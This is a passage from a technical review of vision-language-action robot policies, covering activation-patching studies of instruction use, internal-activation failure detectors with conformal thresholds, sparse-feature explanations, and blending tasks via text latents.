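The low scores on LIBERO-Goal are expected because all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that guessed the task would succeed about 10% of the time. The high scores with correct instructions show that these policies use language there. SmolVLA departs from the general pattern. It needs the instruction on LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT barely does, but hardly needs it on easy MetaWorld tasks.

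A policy can use an instruction to select a task without understanding the instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 rollouts, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. The policy may recognise the words associated with a task and ignore "do not", which its training demonstrations gave it little reason to learn.

Fei and colleagues changed the goal as well as the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success at the new goal dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to do the original task. Zhou and colleagues likewise saw a robot put away the salad dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These policies' success with reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that they understand the wording.

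Grant and colleagues go further and argue that π0.5 needs an object's name to start a task but doesn't use it to decide where to go. They changed the name and found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up. Their claim can't be true of instructions in general, because π0.5 chooses correctly among the LIBERO-Goal tasks. It may rely on the whole phrase more than on the noun, so changing one word has little effect.

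Another experiment by Grant and colleagues doesn't separate the influence of vision from that of language, though its result seems to favour vision. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal. Injecting backbone activations recorded under the correct instruction raised the success rate to 80%. Grant and colleagues describe the backbone as the visual pathway, but it also processes the instruction, so the injected activations could have supplied the missing instruction's information.

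### Where the instruction affects the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the effect of language inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects that weren't in the scene, and leaving the instruction empty.

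Their main test was activation patching. They ran the policy with the changed instruction, then ran it again with one layer's attention output restored from the run with the original instruction. If $M$ is the error in the predicted movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

$$M(\text{changed, with layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{changed}).$$

If the error is 0.30 with the changed instruction and 0.22 after the restoration, the effect is −0.08, so that layer carries information from the instruction that improves the prediction. Because testing every layer this way is slow, Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the error. They then checked selected layers with the exact method.

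Both policies reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, but little when it used synonyms or general words or named absent objects. Language had its strongest effect in the early layers of GR00T, while in π0.5 the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

The gradient estimates are reliable for GR00T, where their correlation with the exact effects was 0.946, but not for π0.5, where it was 0.089. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign at several layers. In the exact measurements, restoring the original activation reduced the error, as expected if the policy uses words such as "left". Wulff and Cangelosi also report that π0.5 reacts more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, but this difference comes from the gradient estimates and needs an exact test.

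These results are evidence against the view that π0.5 ignores language, but they don't show that it interprets language correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly turned right after the instruction changed from "left" to "right" would also have a larger error. They also ran no rollouts. Many of the sampled moments probably come from while the robot was carrying an object, when the image already shows which object it picked up and changing the noun may have little effect.

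### Lost steerability after fine-tuning

A policy might also lose its ability to follow new instructions during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Breaking Lock-In*, using VLAs fine-tuned on little data. According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot also failed when objects moved, and attributed this to drift in the visual encoder. If so, the encoder's output would no longer describe the scene in the way the rest of the policy learned to use before fine-tuning.

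Grant and colleagues disagree and place the problem later, in the action pathway. Their evidence is that their probes for the prompt's category remain accurate in the late layers. But those probes don't test whether the encoder still represents where an object is, so they can't rule out Huang and colleagues' explanation.

To compare the encoder directly before and after fine-tuning, researchers could train probes for object positions on both versions and test them with objects in new places. If the probes could still read the positions after fine-tuning but the arm went to the old place, the fault would probably be in the layers after the encoder. Restoring the original encoder's activations in the fine-tuned policy would show whether the encoder's drift affects the movement, provided the later layers can still use those activations.

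## Predicting failure and recombining behaviour in unseen tasks

A task can be unseen in several ways. It may be a new combination of known parts, such as picking up the cream cheese as in one training task and putting it where another task puts the bowl. It may be a known task with the objects moved, or it may need an object or a movement that the training data lacks. A task may also be new to the failure detector but not to the policy, since researchers often test a detector on tasks that only the policy was trained on. Such a test shows whether the detector transfers to tasks it hasn't seen, but not how well it works when the task is also new to the policy.

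Researchers have tested using a robot policy's internal representations to detect when a rollout is failing and to combine parts of trained tasks into a new one.

### How a detector raises an alarm

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that later papers use as their main comparison. At each step $t$, a small network $g$ reads the activation $e_t$ from the policy's last layer. In the simpler of its two versions, the failure score is a running total,

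$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_k)),$$

and training pushes it up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The other version uses a recurrent network (an LSTM), whose output also depends on earlier activations. Both need only one label per rollout and add less than a millisecond per step. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful rollouts. In a simple version, we collect 19 successful rollouts, record the highest score in each, and use the 18th lowest of those scores as the threshold. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the rollout. The guarantee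 covers only false alarms, so the detector can still miss many failures. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the new task differs from those used for calibration.

Even a modest false alarm rate can be costly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and the detector catches 80 of them but also stops 10% of the 900 successful ones. It then raises 170 alarms, of which only 80, or 47%, are real. The general formula, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use to interpret alarms, is

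$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that fail, TPR the share of failures caught and FPR the share of successes stopped. If a lower threshold caught 90 failures but stopped 20% of the successes, only a third of the alarms would be real. In an unfamiliar setting where half of the rollouts fail, the original rates would make 89% of alarms real. But novelty may also raise the false alarm rate, and at 40% the figure would drop to 67%.

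### Detectors that use the whole activation

SAFE's main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a failed rollout gets a higher score than a successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the running-total version scored 81.4% on tasks used to train the detector and 78.0% on held-out ones. The best alternative on held-out tasks, which compares each activation with its nearest neighbours in earlier successes and failures, scored 73.9%.

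In the LIBERO tests, the policies had been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the three held-out tasks were new only to the detector. The real-robot test was harder because it used π0-FAST without any demonstrations of the 13 tasks. Three of these tasks were also held back from the detector, which again did better than the alternatives. But in two of the examples from that robot, the detector raised the alarm only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

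Late alarms may partly result from SAFE's labels, which mark every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rollout-level labels, but its training requires only that the highest failure score in a failed rollout exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The paper reports gains of up to 11.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy over the strongest comparable classifier.

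Podolinsky and colleagues go further and train their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed rollout before the failure. Gemini, a language model that processes video, marked the moment of failure in each recording. VLA-TuG reads a backbone layer of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes no later than the marked failure. Each score below is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

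| Held out from the detector | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, running total | VLA-TuG | VLA-TuG on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, single tasks | 40.4% | 42.3% | 40.2% | 67.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 41.2% | 46.2% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| LIBERO-X, whole skills | 30.1% | 23.5% | 39.0% | 67.8% |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 34.9% | 39.9% | 47.9% | 75.1% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 51.2% | 39.2% | 47.4% | 70.5% |
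| Real robot, one of eight tasks | 25.1% | 20.2% | 25.8% | 47.6% |

LIBERO-X is a larger set of simulated tasks, and its rows separate new combinations from new movements. For a new combination, the detector's training data includes the skill, the object and the destination, but not together. When a whole skill is held out, such as pushing a button, the training data doesn't include that movement at all. VLA-TuG clearly beats both versions of SAFE only on held-out skills and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5.

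All the detectors are much less accurate on held-out tasks. A detector whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score about 20% on this measure, so none of them gave much early warning on the real robot's held-out tasks.

### Thresholds under changed conditions

Podolinsky and colleagues also replace the usual conformal threshold with one that limits both false alarms and missed failures. If no threshold meets both targets with enough confidence, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, the method met both targets on familiar tasks. On held-out tasks, it met the false alarm target in 40 to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for the conformal methods. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it excludes the runs in which its detector was too weak to certify. Returning no threshold is still useful,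 because an engineer then knows before deployment that the detector cannot meet its targets.

Another remedy is to calibrate on conditions closer to those the robot will meet. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) added distractor objects or reworded instructions, reran the policy, and used the new rollouts to train and calibrate SAFE's detector. They then tested it on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and changed starting poses. The area under their curve rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These values come from a limited sweep of thresholds and are not comparable with ordinary AUROC. The test also mixes several kinds of novelty, so we can't tell which ones the extra data helps with.

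Their results for π0 show how weak a detector can be in such conditions. SAFE scored 0.41 and the improved detector 0.54 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. Always predicting failure scored 0.73, because more than half of the rollouts failed. The detectors' scores are averages over nine thresholds, some very strict, so the best single threshold would do better.

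*VLA-FAIL* (2026) doesn't need failed rollouts. It measures how far the last layer's activation is from those in the fine-tuning data, and how much successive action chunks disagree. But the distance could also grow when the robot works well in a new kitchen. Testing on successful rollouts in new scenes would show whether this causes false alarms.

### Detecting failure from named features

A dense detector's score doesn't show why it raised an alarm. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a detector called MIND from sparse autoencoder features, so each alarm comes with a list of the features that caused it.

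The autoencoders were trained on individual tokens and have four times as many features as the layer has coordinates, which gives 16,384 features for layer 20 of OpenVLA. A list of concepts was fixed before any feature was examined. Some concepts describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closes next". A feature gets a name if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires at least 5% of the times the concept is true. It must then pass the same test on new episodes.

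For each LIBERO suite, Ahmed and colleagues fitted OpenVLA's features on nine tasks with 12 starting states each. At eight new starting states, action names still applied to 15 to 31 features per suite, and state names to 13 to 28. Some names also applied on the tenth task, which they had left out entirely. Neurons, raw coordinates, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no names that still applied. Two autoencoders with different random initializations shared 81 to 83% of their named features.

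They argue that Swann and colleagues found a large share of memorised features because they averaged over tokens and named features by eye. The naming rule is a better test than inspection, but fewer than 60 of 16,384 features per suite kept these names. The rest could be memorised or represent something that isn't on the list. The tenth task was also familiar to the policy and shared its scene, objects or destination with the other nine. The result therefore shows that some names still apply when the task changes within a suite. The experiment didn't test new objects or movements.

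To detect failure, MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. In the main version, the score is a weighted sum $s = w \cdot z + w_0$ of these numbers. It therefore splits exactly into contributions,

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar z_j),$$

where the bars mark averages over successful frames. Suppose a "bowl grasped" feature is normally active in 60% of recent frames but is now silent, and its weight is −2. It adds 1.2 to the score. If a "gripper closes next" feature has been active in 70% of frames instead of the usual 10%, with a weight of 1.5, it adds 0.9. MIND would report these two concepts as the main reasons for the alarm.

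Ahmed and colleagues compared this detector with one trained the same way on the whole activation. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful episodes that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | Test conditions | Whole activation | Named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | New starting states and a tenth task | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | Same | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
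| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Same | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | Known tasks, shifted objects | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | Known task, new episodes | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | Known task, new episodes | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | Known task, new attempts | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | Known task, new attempts | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

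The named features detect failures about as well as the whole activation does. The best evidence comes from tests in which Ahmed and colleagues moved the objects by up to 13 cm and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, which made π0.5 fail in 30% of its attempts. On 77 failures and 88 successes with new layouts, a detector using the named features caught 99% of the failures, and one using the whole activation caught 95%. The training data contained similar shifts, so these results don't show how detection would work with larger ones.

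The evidence for unseen tasks is weaker. The OpenVLA scores combine the unseen tenth task with new starting states of the other nine, and the paper gives no separate detection score for the tenth. Ahmed and colleagues didn't run SAFE, so the two detectors can't be ranked.

MIND mostly recognises failures that have already begun. It typically raised an alarm 10 steps after the onset of failure on π0.5 and 17 to 28 steps after it on OpenVLA. This is still much faster than raising an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones, a method with a delay of 49 to 158 steps. In a variant that combines three scores, only 7 to 21% of OpenVLA alarms came before the onset, compared with 29 to 38% for the whole activation on two of the suites. Ahmed and colleagues see the smaller share of early alarms as an advantage, because very early alarms may reflect harmless differences between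 episodes. However, an alarm raised after a robot has dropped a bowl is too late to prevent the fall.

On the real arm, the uncertainty intervals for both main detectors include chance performance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left few frames of each failure to learn from. The best variant scored 0.84 on the pot task and caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes. That score is probably optimistic because it is the highest of several variants tested.

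### Whether the explanations are correct

A language model turns MIND's record of active features into a short note. If the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or started closing too early. MIND attributes the failure to early closing if the "gripper closes next" feature was active while the "gripper near bowl" feature was inactive.

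Ahmed and colleagues checked these notes against both the record of features and the simulator's failure labels. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about matters such as the grasp and the placement agreed with the record. But the type of failure given in the note matched the simulator's label for only 15 of 48 failures, compared with 16 for a simple rule applied to the same record. On π0.5 in simulation, the note was right for 33% of detected failures and the rule for 36%. The notes therefore describe the record fairly well, but the record often doesn't identify the type of failure.

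The 5% requirement in the naming rule may be part of the problem. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive in most of the frames where the robot holds the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy failed to represent a grasp. Having several features with the same name helps only if they are active at different times.

A feature's name also doesn't show that the feature causes the movement it describes. On OpenVLA, forcing a named feature to a high value on the tenth task moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. But on π0.5, forcing the feature for movement along +x reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, even though the feature's activity predicts it. To check an explanation such as "closed too early", researchers could suppress the closing feature until the gripper reaches the bowl and see whether the grasp then succeeds.

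VLA-TuG gives a coarser explanation by naming one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp. On held-out LIBERO-X tasks, its top prediction was right up to 79% more often than always naming the most common type, but on the real robot it was right only 8% more often. Podolinsky and colleagues also show examples in which an alarm paused the robot, a correction moved the gripper towards its target, and the task succeeded. The targets were a mushroom the robot had to pick up and the left compartment of a rack, where it had to put a bowl. They present these as demonstrations and didn't measure how often such corrections work.

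### Blending two trained tasks

To recombine behaviour, the robot has to carry out part of one task and then part of another. This is a harder test than failure detection, which needs only a reliable sign that something is going wrong. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) tests recombination with π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The training tasks include putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, but not putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

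For each training task, Li ran the policy on 20 demonstrations and recorded the activations at the instruction tokens in every layer except the last. Li averaged these over all time steps and called the result the task's text latent, $T$. To check that $T$ represents the task, Li replaced the instruction with blanks and added $T$ to the activations. Success rates on three LIBERO suites were 81 to 94%, compared with 16 to 28% with blanks alone.

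To combine two tasks, Li keeps the new task's written instruction and changes the activations $h$ at its tokens to

$$h + (1-\alpha)(T_1 - T_2) + \alpha\,(T_2 - T_1) = h + (1-2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2).$$

The factor $1-2\alpha$ scales the edit, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. At the start, the edit adds the cream cheese task and subtracts the cabinet task. It reaches zero halfway through, and by the end it adds the cabinet task and subtracts the cream cheese task. If the blend takes 20 steps, the factor is 0.5 after five steps and −0.5 after fifteen.

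Li ran ten rollouts on each of 20 such combinations. The grasp and placement locations had both appeared in training, but no demonstration connected them.

| Method, with π0 | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Instruction for the new task | 9% |
| Switching between the two old instructions halfway | 69% |
| Blended text latents with the new instruction | 83% |
| Blended text latents with a blank instruction | 25% |

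The comparison with switched instructions is the most informative. It shows that π0 can continue with the second task from a state reached in the first, without an activation edit, so it isn't limited to replaying whole tasks. Its main weakness is in getting both halves from one unfamiliar sentence. The blend adds another 14 percentage points, but only when used with that sentence.

The switch doesn't work for every policy. With it, π0-FAST reached 35%, UniVLA 2% and OpenVLA-OFT 0%. In both methods, a person chooses the two tasks and when to switch between them. Li shortened the blend for one task because the bottle stood close to the bowl. A text latent therefore represents a whole task, and which part the robot carries out depends on the elapsed time. A unit for "pick up the cream cheese" would instead end when the gripper held the cheese, however long that took.

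Other tests of recombination use simpler or more limited units. The codes that Kobayashi and colleagues extracted from their sequence models worked in new orders and layouts, but each code represented moving to a coloured location. MIND's clamped features worked on a held-out task, but they only push the arm in one direction. None of these tests had a separate "carry" unit follow an unfamiliar kind of grasp.

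### Object names tied to places

The new combinations kept the familiar grasping and placing locations. Li changed these locations in a separate test on LIBERO-Object, where the target is always in one of two places during training. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all scored 0%. The arm went to the old place, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket.

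Li then left the targets in their usual places and used only two instructions for all ten tasks: "pick up the cream cheese" for objects in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for objects in the corner. The real cream cheese and soup were often elsewhere in the scene, but the policies still succeeded in 86 to 99% of rollouts, so the name "cream cheese" effectively directed them to the centre of the table.

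The same thing happens with objects that are new to a scene. In one task, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle used to stand and moved the bottle to another familiar place. Given the text latent and instruction for the wine bottle, π0 picked up the juice. Over four tasks of this kind, it succeeded in 85% of rollouts. It succeeds because the new object stands where a familiar one used to, so the result is not evidence of transfer to new objects.

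The demonstrations in LIBERO-Object have only two target places, so a policy could reach every target without recognising any of them. Li's tests therefore support a narrower claim than Li's conclusion that VLAs in general don't understand object identity. The π0.5 that Grant and colleagues fine-tuned on a real arm reached displaced objects when they didn't intervene on its activations, so whether a policy links names to places probably depends on the fine-tuning data.

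### What a person gains from an explanation

Explanations are supposed to help people predict, diagnose or correct a robot's behaviour. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Li tested this with people. Ahmed and colleagues checked their notes against recorded features and labels, but an explanation can match both without helping an operator.

Some of their results suggest the notes could even mislead operators. On the cup-stacking task, the language model named the right failure in 4 of 10 cases but described at most 2 of 8 successful attempts as normal, so an operator who trusted the notes would often interrupt a robot that was working well.

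A useful study would give all operators the same videos and alarms, and give one group feature explanations as well. Another group should get equally fluent notes built from randomly chosen features, because any explanation may make people feel better informed. The operators would predict whether the attempt will fail and choose a correction, which the researchers would then run on the robot. New combinations, shifted layouts and new objects or movements should be scored separately, because an operator who has learned that "cream cheese" sends the robot to the centre of the table could predict the failures in a shifted layout without the notes.

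Li's experiments with text latents did lead to one practical technique, switching the written instruction halfway through the task. This achieved most of the gain, and any operator can do it without access to the activations.
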